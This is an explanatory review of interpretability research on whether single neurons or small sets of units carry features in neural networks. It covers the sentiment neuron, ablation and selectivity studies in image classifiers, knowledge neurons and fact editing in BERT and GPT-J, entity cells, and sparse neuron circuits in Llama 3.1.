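In *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment*, Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever (2017) trained a network on more than 82 million Amazon product reviews, solely to predict the next byte, which in English text is usually one character. The network was an LSTM, an older design than the transformer. An LSTM reads text one step at a time and carries a memory forward, in this case a list of 4,096 numbers. Each number is called a "unit". Unlike a neuron in an MLP, a unit keeps a value from one step to the next. But the LSTM's gates act on each unit separately, as activation functions do on neurons, and Radford and colleagues suggest this may favour single-unit features.

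To find out what the memory contained, they ran labelled reviews through the network, recorded the 4,096 final values and trained a probe to predict from them whether each review was positive or negative. The probe was trained with an L1 penalty, which grows with the sum of the weights' absolute values and pushes most weights to zero. OpenAI's article *Unsupervised sentiment neuron* reports that the probe used surprisingly few units, and that a closer look led to the sentiment neuron. Researchers later used similar probes to look for neurons linked to false answers.

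A threshold on this one unit correctly classified 92.30% of IMDB film reviews, compared with 92.88% for a probe on all 4,096 units. Radford and colleagues took the small difference to suggest that this unit held almost all of the network's information about sentiment.

The two accuracies don't establish this, because they show only that the other 4,095 units add little to the sentiment neuron. Those units could still hold the same information, and the L1 penalty would hide the duplication. Suppose that unit A differs by 2 between positive and negative reviews, unit B differs by 1, and both are equally reliable. To move its score by 1, the probe needs a weight of 0.5 on A or 1 on B. The smaller weight incurs a smaller penalty, so the probe uses A alone and gives B a weight of zero, even though B predicts sentiment just as well.

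The researchers also steered the network's reviews by fixing the unit at 1 or −1 during generation. With the unit at 1, the network wrote lines such as "Best hammock ever!" With the unit at −1, every sample contained negative sentences, but some also contained positive ones. Radford and colleagues suggest that the positive sentences reflect the training data, which had over five times as many five-star reviews as one-star reviews. Another possibility is that other units still carried positive sentiment. These few random samples show that the unit can influence the text, but not how reliably it does so.

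### Deleting the unit from a classifier

Two years later, Donnelly and Roegiest (2019), in *On Interpretability and Feature Representations*, trained new classifiers on the same LSTM's final values, with and without the sentiment neuron. They used four collections of reviews:

| Units available to the classifier | SST (film, sentences) | MR (film, short) | CR (products) | IMDB (film, long) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
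| All 4,096 | 91.76% | 87.52% | 91.38% | 92.28% |
| All except the sentiment neuron | 91.87% | 86.96% | 90.72% | 91.77% |
| Only the sentiment neuron | 88.52% | 84.52% | 88.33% | 91.46% |

Deleting the unit lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point, and on SST it raised accuracy slightly. Donnelly and Roegiest then trained 1,000 classifiers on SST, each with 100 randomly chosen units, and most of them beat the sentiment neuron alone. This is possible because a classifier can combine many weak signals. If 100 units each identified the sentiment correctly 60% of the time and their errors were independent, a majority vote would be right over 97% of the time. Real units' errors are correlated, so combining them helps less. The result still contradicts the claim that the other units carry almost no information about sentiment.

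Deleting the sentiment neuron only from the classifier's input doesn't show that the LSTM could do without it. The neuron was still active while the LSTM read each review, and could pass information to the other units at every step. A direct test, which neither paper reports, would hold the neuron at its average value during reading and measure how much worse the LSTM predicts the next character.

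Donnelly and Roegiest also trained their own version of the network. It too developed a strongly predictive unit, with the sign reversed, so the original result was not specific to one training run.

A further experiment showed that the final values depend heavily on the last few words of a text, which casts doubt on whether they represent the whole text. Adding the word "Wonderful" to the end of every SST text reduced the full classifier's accuracy from 91.76% to 52.17%, and adding "Terrible" reduced it to 72.16%. A classifier that used each unit's average over the whole text stayed at about 89% in both cases. For the much longer IMDB reviews, one added word lowered accuracy by less than two points, but ten added words lowered it to between 50% and 54%.

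### Selective units and important units

Many image classifiers contain units that respond mainly to one class of image. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, tested whether these units matter more than others. They used a small MLP trained on MNIST digits, an 11-layer convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10 and a 50-layer ResNet trained on ImageNet. In the convolutional networks, a unit is a feature map, which consists of the activations of one learned filter at every position in the image.

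Their measure of class selectivity compares a unit's average activation on its favourite class, $\mu_{\max}$, with its average on all other classes, $\mu_{\text{rest}}$:

$$\text{selectivity} = \frac{\mu_{\max} - \mu_{\text{rest}}}{\mu_{\max} + \mu_{\text{rest}}}$$

A unit that has an average activation of 8 on dogs and 2 on everything else has a selectivity of 0.6. Selectivity is 0 for a unit with the same average on every class and 1 for a unit that is active on only one class.

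Morcos and colleagues set each unit to zero in turn and recorded how much the network's loss rose. In the MNIST network, the rank correlation between a unit's selectivity and this rise was only 0.095. In the CIFAR-10 network it was −0.428, so more selective units tended to matter less, mostly because of the early layers. In the ImageNet network, removing selective units did no more harm than removing unselective ones. They concluded that studying highly selective units may give a misleading picture of how a network works.

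This result is possible because the selectivity formula doesn't measure how much a unit affects the next layer. A unit that averages 0.1 on dogs and 0 on every other class has a selectivity of 1, even if it adds almost nothing to that layer. A wheel detector could score much lower because it responds to cars, buses and bicycles, yet still help the network recognize all three. Morcos and colleagues point out that they measured selectivity for classes, not for features such as wheels, so their finding may not apply to feature detectors.

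They replaced activations with zero because replacing them with the mean did more damage, the reverse of what Li and Janson found in GPT-2. Rarely active units may explain the difference, since mean ablation activates them on images where they should be inactive, as with neuron D in the four-neuron example.

### Networks that memorise

Morcos and colleagues also removed increasing numbers of units in random order. They compared networks trained on correct labels with networks trained on partly or fully random labels, which a network can only memorise. Accuracy on the training images fell faster in the networks that had memorised more.

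The same difference appeared among networks trained on correct labels. Of 200 networks with the same design, trained on the same CIFAR-10 images, the five that performed best on new images withstood the removal of units better than the five that performed worst. Across 192 CIFAR-10 networks with different training settings, robustness to removal had a rank correlation of 0.914 with accuracy on new images.

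The proposed explanation is that memorising uses more of a network's capacity than learning a general rule, so removing a random unit is more likely to destroy something the network uses. A network could be fragile because nearly every unit matters a little, so fragility doesn't imply that a few units dominate.

Dropout, which switches off random units during training, only partly protected networks trained on random labels against the removal of units. These networks tolerated removals up to about the fraction switched off in training, and then deteriorated quickly. Morcos and colleagues suggest that a memorising network makes just enough copies of its information to survive dropout.

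Later work looked for the units responsible for memorising particular training examples. *Can Neural Network Memorization Be Localized?* (2023) found that a small set of neurons, often spread over several layers, is responsible for memorising many of these examples. *Finding NeMo* (2024) searched an image generator for neurons that make it reproduce training images. For prompts that led to near-exact copies, the median number of such neurons was four, and 28 prompts had only one. Deactivating the identified neurons made the images more varied, while deactivating random neurons had no noticeable effect.

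### Damage to particular classes

Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, replied that overall accuracy is the wrong measure of a unit's importance. They took an AlexNet trained to recognise 365 kinds of place and removed a unit that responds to beds. Overall accuracy fell from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy fell by 23 points on youth hostels and by 15 on bedrooms. Removing a unit that responds to waterfalls lowered accuracy on waterfalls by 50 points.

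Overall accuracy hides such damage because a 50-point fall in one class out of 365 lowers it by only 0.14 points, and small gains in other classes can offset even that.

Zhou and colleagues confirmed that removing a more selective unit reduces overall accuracy less. But removing a more selective unit also caused a larger drop in accuracy on whichever class was worst affected. More than half of the units in the last convolutional layer, when removed, lowered accuracy on at least one class by over 10 points.

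The worst of 365 results will look bad partly by chance. As a control, the researchers rotated the layer's activations at random, set one coordinate to zero and rotated them back, which removes a random mixture of units instead of a single one. This did less damage to the worst-affected class than removing a single unit did, which supports the view that individual units specialise.

Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, took the argument further with VGG-16, another place classifier. For each class, they ranked the 512 units of the last convolutional layer by the damage each did when removed. The four most important units for "ski resort" responded to snow, mountains, houses and trees. The researchers then removed groups of units without retraining and tested the network on images it had not seen:

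| Units left in the layer | Accuracy at telling ski resorts from other places | Accuracy over all 365 classes |
|---|---|---|
| All 512 | 81.4% | 53.3% |
| All except the 4 most important for ski resorts | 64.0% | Not given |
| All except the 20 most important | 53.5% | 52.6% |
| Only the 20 most important | 77.7% | 2.1% |
| Guessing | 50% | 0.27% |

Twenty units, about 4% of the layer, were thus necessary and nearly sufficient for recognising ski resorts. Results were similar for other classes, each with its own set of 20 units. Removing a class's 20 units reduced accuracy to an average of 53.0%, while keeping only those 20 lowered it by an average of 3.6 percentage points.

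This is much stronger evidence than the sentiment neuron provided, because the network ran without the units. It also shows that small groups of units explain the network's output. No single unit represents ski resorts, and a snow detector can help with other classes too. Bau and colleagues found that the units with the clearest meanings tended to be important for many classes.

In a related experiment on a network that generates pictures of churches, removing 20 units linked to trees erased more than half of the tree area. Activating 20 door units could add a door to a building but not to a tree or the sky, so their effect depended on the rest of the picture.

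### Changing selectivity during training

Removing a unit shows whether a finished network relies on it. It cannot show whether the network had to develop such a unit in the first place, and it can miss an important feature that has several copies. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity considered harmful*, avoided both problems by changing what the network learned. They added the average selectivity of all units to the training loss:

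$$\text{loss} = \text{classification loss} - \alpha \times \text{average selectivity}$$

A negative $\alpha$ penalises selective units and a positive one rewards them. In ResNet18, trained on a reduced version of ImageNet, a mild penalty lowered average selectivity from 0.35 to 0.22 and raised accuracy from 51.57% to 53.60%. A stronger penalty lowered selectivity to 0.12 and left accuracy about the same as with no penalty. In ResNet20, trained on CIFAR-10, selectivity could be reduced by a factor of about 20 with a drop in accuracy of roughly two percentage points. Rewarding selectivity lowered accuracy in every network, down to about 25% in ResNet18 at the highest $\alpha$.

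Under the penalty, a network might keep the same selectivity in combinations of units rather than in single units. Leavitt and Morcos therefore searched each layer for the combination with the highest selectivity. This highest selectivity also fell as the penalty grew, except in the last two convolutional layers, where it hardly changed.

These results are compatible with those of Zhou and Bau. A trained classifier can depend on its bed detector to recognise youth hostels, even though another classifier could learn the task with units that are less selective. Similarly, a trained model can depend on attention sinks even though another could learn to work without them. Leavitt and Morcos also measured only overall accuracy, so they could have missed losses in a few classes.

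Networks may develop selective units because these units help early in training, even if the trained network doesn't need them. Ranadive, Thakurdesai and colleagues (2023), in *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training*, followed ResNet-50 as it trained on ImageNet. Selectivity rose sharply in the first epoch (one pass through the training images), then fell over the next few epochs in the early and middle layers. Removing selective units from those layers did relatively more harm early in training than later. Penalising selectivity from the start made the final network significantly worse, but a penalty that began at epoch 5 made little difference. The researchers suggest that selective units serve as crude shortcuts while the network is still close to linear, and that most of those left in the early and middle layers are remnants of that early stage.

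In the last group of layers, by contrast, selectivity stayed high, and removing selective units did more harm than removing random ones throughout training. This may partly explain the earlier disagreement, since the examples of beds and ski resorts come from the last convolutional layer. It does not fully explain it, because Morcos and colleagues found no link between selectivity and importance in late layers. The harm from an early penalty also seems to conflict with the gain that Leavitt and Morcos saw in ResNet18, though the networks and image collections differed.

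### Newer tests of single units

Research on newer networks has mostly confirmed that a unit can matter a lot for a few inputs. *Interpreting the Second-Order Effects of Neurons in CLIP* (2024) measured how neurons in CLIP, a model that links images and text, affect the output through later layers. Each neuron had a significant indirect effect on fewer than 2% of images. In an audio model, *What Do Neurons Listen To?* (2026) silenced 26 neurons that respond to classical music and jazz. This harmed recognition of those genres more than silencing 26 random neurons did.

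*Transformers Linearly Represent Highly Structured World Models* (2026) gives the cleanest example, using a transformer that fills in number puzzles. It examined 1,000 boards on which two cells each had only one possible digit. Mean ablation of the neuron or neurons tied to one cell lowered the probability of that cell's correct digit by 0.59 but barely affected the other cell. The other cell serves as a control, because general damage to the network would have affected both.

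High activity remains a poor guide to importance. *Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition* (2026) found that the most active features in the late layers of a vision transformer worked against the classification.

Redundancy is also a problem when removing single units. *Explicit Fuzzy Logic in the Feed-Forward Layer* (2026) studied a language model with units designed to be readable. Removing one of these units changed the next-token predictions by less than 0.001 nats (language-model loss is usually measured in nats). The paper attributes this to copies of the feature in many other units and recommends removing a direction instead. A direction is a weighted combination of units or channels, so removing it deletes the feature from all of them.

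### Sentiment as a direction

Research on sentiment has also moved from single units to directions. *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models* (2023) found that one direction captures most of the difference between positive and negative text in a range of models. Removing this direction from the activations eliminated 76% of the above-chance accuracy on the Stanford Sentiment Treebank. With a loss of that size, a model that is right 90% of the time on two equally common labels would fall to about 60%. Removing the direction only at commas caused nearly half of the measured loss, so the models store a summary of sentiment at tokens that have no sentiment of their own.

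*Nine Emotion Centroids* (2026) repeated this kind of test on three Llama and Qwen models. Removing a direction for positive versus negative emotion lowered their accuracy on sentiment, while removing random directions lowered it by at most 0.88 points. But the control used only three random directions. *Do Language Models Feel the Sentiment?* (2026) used 50 random directions in a steering experiment, and the strongest of them had a larger effect than the unprocessed emotion direction. After the researchers filtered noise from the emotion direction, its effect was larger than that of any of the 50. *Usage-Modulated Sentiment Representations in Large Language Models* (2026) argues that one direction may also be too few, because the representation of sentiment may depend on how a text uses it.

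Recent research still studies individual neurons. *Do LLMs "Feel"?* (2025) ranked the MLP neurons in each layer for each emotion and set the top ones to zero. Removing two to four neurons per layer caused most of the drop in the model's emotion score, and removing up to 128 per layer lowered it only a little more. Two to four per layer would total 60 to 120 neurons in a 30-layer model. The score measures how far the residual stream points along an emotion direction, so this test doesn't show how much the generated text would change.

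## Knowledge neurons and the claim that a fact sits in a few units

Many units carry sentiment, which is unsurprising because it runs through a whole text. A single fact, such as that Dublin is the capital of Ireland, might need far fewer. BERT fills in blanks, so it counts as knowing this fact if it completes "The capital of Ireland is ___" correctly. In *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers*, Dai, Dong and colleagues (2021) called the neurons that make the correct word more likely "knowledge neurons". They proposed that about four of these neurons express a fact in BERT-base, which has 12 MLP layers with 3,072 neurons each.

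### Integrated gradients

To find these neurons, Dai and colleagues adapted integrated gradients, an attribution method that measures how much each part of an input, such as a pixel, affects the output. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) introduced the method in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*.

An ordinary gradient is zero wherever the output has levelled off. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example $f(x) = 1 - \text{ReLU}(1 - x)$, which rises from 0 at $x = 0$ to 1 at $x = 1$, then stays flat. At $x = 2$ the gradient is zero, which suggests that $x$ has no effect, but lowering $x$ to 0 would lower $f$ from 1 to 0.

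Integrated gradients avoid this by starting from a baseline $x'$, averaging the gradient along the straight line to $x$, and multiplying by the distance travelled:

$$\text{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F(x' + \alpha(x - x'))}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

With a baseline of 0, the gradient in the example is 1 on the first half of the path and 0 on the second half. The average gradient is 0.5 and the distance is 2, so the score is 1, the full change in $f$. With several inputs, the scores always add up to $F(x) - F(x')$, but the division of this total among the inputs is partly a matter of convention. For the function $\min(x_1, x_2)$ with a baseline of (0, 0) and an input of (1, 3), integrated gradients assigns the whole total to $x_1$, while an older method from economics assigns half to each input.

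Dai and colleagues apply the idea to one neuron at a time. Let $P(z)$ be the probability of the correct answer when neuron $i$ has activation $z$ and nothing else in its layer changes. If the neuron's normal activation is $a_i$, its score is

$$\text{Attr}_i = a_i\int_0^1 P'(\alpha a_i)\,d\alpha = P(a_i) - P(0)$$

They approximate the integral in 20 steps. The second equality follows from the fundamental theorem of calculus, so the score is the effect of zero ablation on that neuron. Unlike activation, the score does not depend on how a neuron's weights are scaled. But like any ablation of a single unit, it can miss neurons that duplicate each other, because setting one of them to zero may change nothing.

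### How many neurons per fact

A neuron can score highly because it responds to the grammar of a prompt or to one of its words. To filter out such neurons, Dai and colleagues phrased each fact in several ways, 8.63 on average. Their dataset had 27,738 facts covering 34 relations, such as "capital" and "place of birth". For each phrasing, they selected the neurons that scored above 20% of the highest score. They then kept only the neurons selected for more than 70% of a fact's phrasings.

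Finally, they raised or lowered the 70% threshold for each relation until the average number of neurons per fact was between 2 and 5. The final average was 4.13, mostly in the top layers, but this procedure guaranteed a number in that range. Niu, Liu and colleagues (2024) report in *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?* that at the original 70% threshold, the average for BERT ranges from 0.2 to 29 neurons, depending on the relation. The figure of about four neurons therefore reflects the researchers' chosen range more than a property of BERT.

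For comparison, Dai and colleagues ran the same procedure with activation in place of the attribution score:

| | Neurons chosen by attribution | Neurons chosen by activation |
|---|---|---|
| Neurons per fact | 4.13 | 3.96 |
| Neurons shared by two facts with the same relation | 1.23 | 2.85 |
| Neurons shared by two facts with different relations | 0.09 | 1.92 |
| Change in the correct answer's probability when set to zero | −29.03% | −1.47% |
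| Change in the correct answer's probability when doubled | +31.17% | −1.27% |

The percentages are relative changes, so a probability of 0.60 would fall to about 0.43 or rise to about 0.79. The most active neurons were often the same regardless of the fact, and changing them had little effect on the answer. They resemble neuron C in the four-neuron example, which is highly active on every input.

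The 29% drop is weaker evidence than it looks, because the score selects neurons whose removal lowers the probability of the correct answer. The doubling test is more informative because it raises activations above their normal value, and the score covers only activations between zero and that value.

Dai and colleagues also checked the neurons on sentences from the web that they had not used to choose those neurons. In sentences that mentioned both Ireland and Dublin, for example, they hid "Dublin" and measured the activation of that fact's neurons. Across all facts, the average activation was 0.485 on such sentences, 0.019 on sentences that mentioned only the subject, and −0.018 on random sentences.

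They then tried to change facts by subtracting the old answer's word vector from each neuron's output vector and adding eight times the new answer's. The new answer became BERT's top prediction in 34.4% of cases, compared with none when they edited random neurons. To erase a whole relation, they set the output vectors of its 20 most frequent knowledge neurons to zero. For places of birth, this roughly doubled BERT's perplexity on that relation, from 1,450 to 2,996, and raised perplexity on other relations by only 1.1%. The same edit for places of work raised perplexity on other relations by 10.1%.

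### Facts or patterns of word choice

Niu and colleagues asked whether these neurons hold facts. They ran the same search on grammar, using pairs of sentences that differ in one word, such as "Carl cures those horses" and the ungrammatical "Carl cures that horses". BERT had to fill in the word before the noun.

The search found one neuron for plurals, number 1094 in layer 9, and one for singulars, number 2096 in layer 10 (counting from zero). It identified the plural neuron for every noun paired with "these" or "those", and never for "this" or "that". Setting that neuron to zero made plural words such as "these", "two" and "several" less likely and made most singular ones more likely. By Dai and colleagues' standards, this neuron would store a rule of grammar. The search found the grammar neurons in the same top layers as those for facts, and narrowed both down to a similar degree.

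Yet suppressing the neurons seldom changed which word BERT preferred. The share of correct choices fell from 100% to 94.8% on the main set of sentences, and by 2.0 to 2.7 points on three variants. Effects on facts were also unreliable. When another group tested Dai's editing method on two larger models, its success rate ranged from 1.66% to 47.86%.

Suppressing the plural neuron also made "scattered" less likely. This word usually comes before a plural noun but does not require one, since "scattered rioting" is correct English. Niu and colleagues conclude that the neuron tracks which words tend to occur together, and that MLP neurons in general store "token expression patterns" rather than knowledge.

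The grammar result alone does not show that the factual neurons lack facts, because a search for plural neurons should find them if they exist. The point about "scattered" is more serious, and some of Dai's own examples can be read the same way. The two web sentences that most activated the neurons for Ireland's capital both contained the word "capital", and the two that activated them least did not. A neuron that responds to "capital" near "Ireland" would produce this pattern without representing the relation. Sentences such as "Investors in Dublin raised capital for Ireland's airports" would help distinguish the two possibilities.

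### Tracing a fact and editing it

In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested the broader assumption that the best place to edit a fact is where the model stores it. They used GPT-J, an open model with 28 layers and six billion parameters, and 652 facts it could complete correctly.

They located each fact with causal tracing. Given the prompt "The Space Needle is in the city of", GPT-J assigns "Seattle" a probability of 0.923. Adding random noise to the vectors for "The Space Needle" lowers this to 0.001. The researchers then restore the original MLP outputs at one token position, for five neighbouring layers at a time, and see how much of the probability returns:

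$$\text{tracing effect} = \frac{P_{\text{restored}} - P_{\text{noised}}}{P_{\text{original}} - P_{\text{noised}}}$$

If the restored outputs raise the probability to 0.462, the effect is 0.5. A large effect suggests that those layers' outputs carry the fact.

Hase and colleagues edited each fact with ROME, a method by Meng and colleagues that changes the matrix of neurons' output vectors in a single MLP layer so that the model gives a chosen false answer. They measured an edit's success as the rise in the false answer's probability divided by the largest possible rise. They edited each fact separately at nine layers and compared each edit's success with the tracing effect at that layer.

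At layer 6, the usual choice for ROME in GPT-J, the correlation between the tracing effect and edit success was −0.13. At most other layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variance in edit success, and adding the tracing effect raised this only to 94.8%.

ROME's average success in this comparison was 99% at layer 6 and above 96% at every other layer tested except the last, so there was little variation for tracing to explain. Hase and colleagues repeated the analysis with three other editing methods and with other goals, such as erasing a fact or strengthening it. Success varied more in many of these tests, but the tracing effect never explained more than an extra 3.2% of the variance. It explained the most when the goal was to make the model give the right answer despite noise in the subject, a task designed to imitate tracing. The results were no different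 when they looked only at the 74 facts that tracing placed in a few layers.

This experiment concerns whole layers, so it does not directly test the neurons Dai identified. It does weaken one argument for them, that a successful edit confirms where a fact is stored.

Niu and colleagues add that ROME's edits can be shallow. After they edited GPT-2 XL to say that the capital of Canada is Rome, the model still completed "Ottawa is the capital of" with "Canada". After another edit, it recommended a lawyer for a "toothache" but still a dentist for "tooth pain". They take this as evidence that ROME changes associations between words, not knowledge. The Canada example could also mean that the model stores the two directions of the fact separately and the edit changed only one.

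### Why a good place to edit need not be where recall happens

The best defence of localisation comes from Hase and colleagues themselves. Tracing is meant to find the parts of the network that carry a fact during recall, which may not be the parts where an edit would most effectively change the answer. Suppose layers 16 to 20 together add 5 to the score for "Seattle". An edit to layer 6 that adds 8 to the score for "Rome" would outweigh this and change the answer. Tracing would still correctly show that layers 16 to 20 normally supply "Seattle".

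In a real model, later layers also respond to the edit, so the scores would not simply add up. Hase and colleagues suggest that many layers could store a given fact and that some happen to do so. They admit that this would be surprising, because swapping a transformer's layers usually damages it badly.

This reply also weakens the defenders' own evidence, because if an edit can succeed where a fact is not stored, its success cannot show where the fact is stored. Dai's 34.4% success rate then shows only that the neurons can influence the answer, as any steering result does.

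If BERT gives "Dublin" a probability of 0.90 and suppressing the knowledge neurons reduces it by the average proportion, the probability would fall to about 0.64, and "Dublin" would still be the top answer. The neurons would therefore help explain BERT's confidence in "Dublin", but not why that answer ranks first.

The probability of "Dublin" alone also doesn't show what a neuron contributes. A neuron that favours city names over words such as "the" makes both "Dublin" and "London" more likely. Facts with the same relation share on average 1.23 of their roughly four neurons, so some of these neurons may represent "capital city" in general. To explain why the model chose Dublin over London, one would have to replace the neurons' activations with their averages and measure how the difference between the two cities changes. Niu's grammar test makes this kind of comparison between "these" and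 "this", though it replaces the activations with zero, and the neurons seldom decided the outcome in that test.

### The dispute in current models

Researchers still use Dai's method. *Knowing Bias, Doing Better* (2026) applies it to find neurons linked to knowledge about social bias, and *Identifying Multi-modal Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers via Two-stage Filtering* (2025) searches for knowledge neurons in models that handle images and text. But *Knowledge Localization in Mixture-of-Experts LLMs Using Cross-Lingual Inconsistency* (2026) describes integrated gradients and causal tracing as often imprecise, and newer attribution methods look for circuits of neurons rather than individual neurons.

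The most direct challenge is *Darkness Visible* (2026), which applied Dai's attribution score to one layer of a language model on 20 prompts. Eight neurons each ranked in the top 20 for at least 16 of the prompts, even though the answers ranged from "Paris" to "Jupiter". Setting each prompt's top 20 neurons to zero raised the correct answer's probability by 8.0 percentage points on average. *Darkness Visible* concludes that these neurons route information rather than store it. They push the model towards function words such as "the", and the fact arrives through attention.

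Three of the eight neurons have the same layer and number as neurons that Niu and colleagues linked to masculine pronouns in GPT-2. The match is very unlikely to be chance, so the two papers probably describe the same neurons. That would fit a general role better than storage of particular facts. The 8-point rise is harder to interpret because, by Dai's formula, setting a single neuron with a positive score to zero lowers the answer's probability. The ranking may have included neurons with negative scores, or the neurons may behave differently when removed together. Dai and colleagues found almost no overlap between the neurons for different relations in BERT, so the result may not carry over to that model.

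Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026), in *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, looked for the layers that Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B need to recall a fact, using prompts such as "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is". They first found the earliest layer after which the representation of "Angela Merkel" needs no further processing for the model to answer "German". They then let only some of the layers up to that point process her name. In the skipped layers, they inserted activations from the same prompt about Bill Gates, whose mother tongue is English. If the model still answered "German", it did not need the skipped layers.

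For most facts, the model needed several layers, often with gaps between them. Most facts could also be recovered through at least one alternative set of layers, usually deeper and longer than the set the model normally uses. These results could explain the mismatch that Hase and colleagues found, since an edit can succeed at any step that recall needs, even if the fact is not stored there. They also mean that if ablating a layer left the answer intact, this would not prove the layer irrelevant, because another route might replace it. The search is greedy, skipping as many layers as possible at each step, so it finds sets from which no layer can be dropped, but not necessarily the smallest set.

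The best recent evidence for single neurons comes from Yona, Barzilay and colleagues (2026), in *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico*. They looked for neurons that respond to one person or place whatever the question, and called them "entity cells". For each of 200 well-known entities, they recorded every MLP neuron's activation at the last token of the name in varied prompts, such as "The origin of Donald Trump". They standardised the activations against 399 general prompts and ranked the neurons by

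$$S = \frac{(\text{average activation})^2}{\text{standard deviation of activation}}$$

A neuron with an average of 6 scores 36 if its standard deviation is 1, but 12 if its standard deviation is 3. In Qwen2.5-7B, the highest-scoring neuron was in one of the first six of 28 layers for 99% of the entities. For Barack Obama, most misspellings and variants of his name led to the same neuron.

Multiplying the Obama neuron's activation by −3 lowered the model's recall score for facts about him from 1.0 to 0.123, while the score for Trump stayed at 0.996. Of the 200 neurons, 131 passed a similar test. Reversing an activation is harsher than removing it, because the neuron then produces the opposite of its normal output. Some of the drop in recall may therefore come from false information rather than from the loss of the neuron's normal output.

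The reverse experiment is more convincing. Yona and colleagues replaced names with "X", as in "Who is the spouse of X?", gave X the average representation of many entities, and then activated a single entity cell. On 109 questions that the model could answer with the real name, the right answer was among its top five next tokens 63.3% of the time with the matching cell, and 1.8% of the time with either another entity's cell or none. They chose the activation strength separately for each entity, which may inflate the success rate, but the controls still show that the cell steers the model towards a particular entity.

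Entity cells differ from Dai's knowledge neurons, which are mostly in the top layers, at the position of the answer, and are each tied to one fact. An entity cell is in the early layers, at the position of the name, and gives access to different facts about the same person. It can therefore identify the person in the question while later layers supply the spouse or birthplace. This is compatible with Hochman's finding that recall takes several steps.

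The evidence for entity cells was weaker in the six other models that Yona and colleagues tested, including versions of Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B, the two that Hochman and colleagues studied. Those models may have more alternative routes to the same fact. Applying Hochman's method to Qwen2.5-7B would test this, since a model that depends on single entity cells should have few routes that avoid them.

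## Small neuron circuits in Llama 3.1 and in networks trained with few connections

Even if a single neuron identifies the person in a question, the model needs other components to find and produce the answer. Researchers therefore also look for circuits, small sets of units that are enough for a given behaviour. Many have avoided building circuits from neurons because one neuron often responds to several unrelated things. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, argue that this was a mistake. In their main experiment, about 200 neurons were enough for Llama 3.1 8B to choose between singular and plural verbs almost as well as the whole model.

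### Choosing between singular and plural verbs

The experiment uses unfinished sentences in four templates. Each sentence has a partner that differs in whether one noun is singular or plural, so that a different form of the verb should follow:

| Template | Sentence and next word | Partner and next word |
|---|---|---|
| Simple | The parents → are | The parent → is |
| Subject inside a relative clause | The athlete that the managers → like | The athlete that the manager → likes |
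| Subject before a relative clause | The athlete that the managers like → does | The athletes that the managers like → do |
| Subject before a prepositional phrase | The secretaries near the cars → have | The secretary near the cars → has |

For each template, the researchers used 300 training pairs to choose neurons and 40 held-out pairs to test them. They measured $m$, the model's logit for the correct verb form minus its logit for the other form. Logits are the scores that a model converts into probabilities. If $m$ is 4, the model assigns the correct form about 55 times the probability of the other.

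To test a circuit $C$, the researchers let its neurons run normally and set all other neurons to their averages. They then did the reverse, setting the circuit's neurons to their averages and letting the others run. With $M$ for the full model, $\varnothing$ for the model with every neuron at its average, and $\overline{C}$ for everything outside the circuit, the two test scores are

$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(M) - m(\varnothing)}, \qquad \text{completeness} = \frac{m(\overline{C}) - m(\varnothing)}{m(M) - m(\varnothing)}$$

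where each $m$ is an average over the test sentences. A perfect circuit has a faithfulness of 1, because it does as well as the full model, and a completeness of 0, because nothing outside it can do the job. The second name is confusing, since a lower number means a more complete circuit.

Suppose that $m$ is 4.0 for the full model and 0.5 when every neuron is set to its average value. If the circuit alone gives 3.65, its faithfulness is (3.65 − 0.5) / (4.0 − 0.5) = 0.9. If the model without the circuit gives 0.85, completeness is (0.85 − 0.5) / 3.5 = 0.1. The circuit accounts for most of the preference for the correct verb, although without it the model still gives that verb about 2.3 times the probability of the other.

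### Neurons instead of output coordinates

According to Arora and colleagues, earlier comparisons made neurons look worse than they are because they used the coordinates of the MLP layer's output instead of the neurons themselves. In Llama 3.1 8B, each MLP layer has 14,336 neurons, and a matrix called the down-projection turns their activations into the 4,096 numbers that the layer adds to the residual stream. This matrix consists of the neurons' output vectors $v_i$, so each of these numbers mixes the activations of all the layer's neurons.

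If a neuron detects plural nouns and writes to every channel, including it takes one unit in a circuit built from neurons but up to 4,096 in a circuit built from output coordinates. Each of those coordinates also includes part of what every other neuron writes. In experiments, circuits built from activations before the down-projection were about 100 times smaller than circuits built from output coordinates with the same faithfulness.

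Arora and colleagues attribute the difference to the activation function, which makes neurons, unlike output coordinates, a privileged basis. Consistent with this, neurons had more extreme attribution scores than output coordinates, so fewer of them were needed to reach the same total. The highest-scoring neurons were also spread through the model's layers, while the highest-scoring output coordinates were concentrated in the last two.

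### RelP

The second change was a better way to choose neurons. The researchers first ranked them by integrated gradients, which averages the gradient over a range of activations. With this method, they needed somewhat larger circuits than when they used a popular alternative to neurons. They then switched to RelP (relevance patching), which uses one gradient calculation per sentence instead of ten.

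RelP computes the gradient in a simplified copy of the model that gives the same output on the sentence in question. Three of the simplifications hold part of the calculation constant:

- RMSNorm divides by the same number as in the original run, whatever happens to its input.
- Swish, which is $z$ times the logistic function of $z$, keeps the logistic part fixed.
- Attention layers keep the same attention weights.

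A neuron's score is the difference between its activations on the two partner sentences, multiplied by the gradient in the simplified model:

$$\text{score} = \big(a(x) - a(x')\big)\,\frac{\partial m_{\text{simplified}}}{\partial a}$$

The rule for Swish shows why this can work better than an ordinary gradient. Swish has its lowest value, about −0.28, at $z = -1.28$. The slope there is zero, so an ordinary gradient would give the input no credit. Holding the logistic function fixed at its value there, about 0.22, gives the input credit for −1.28 × 0.22, the whole −0.28.

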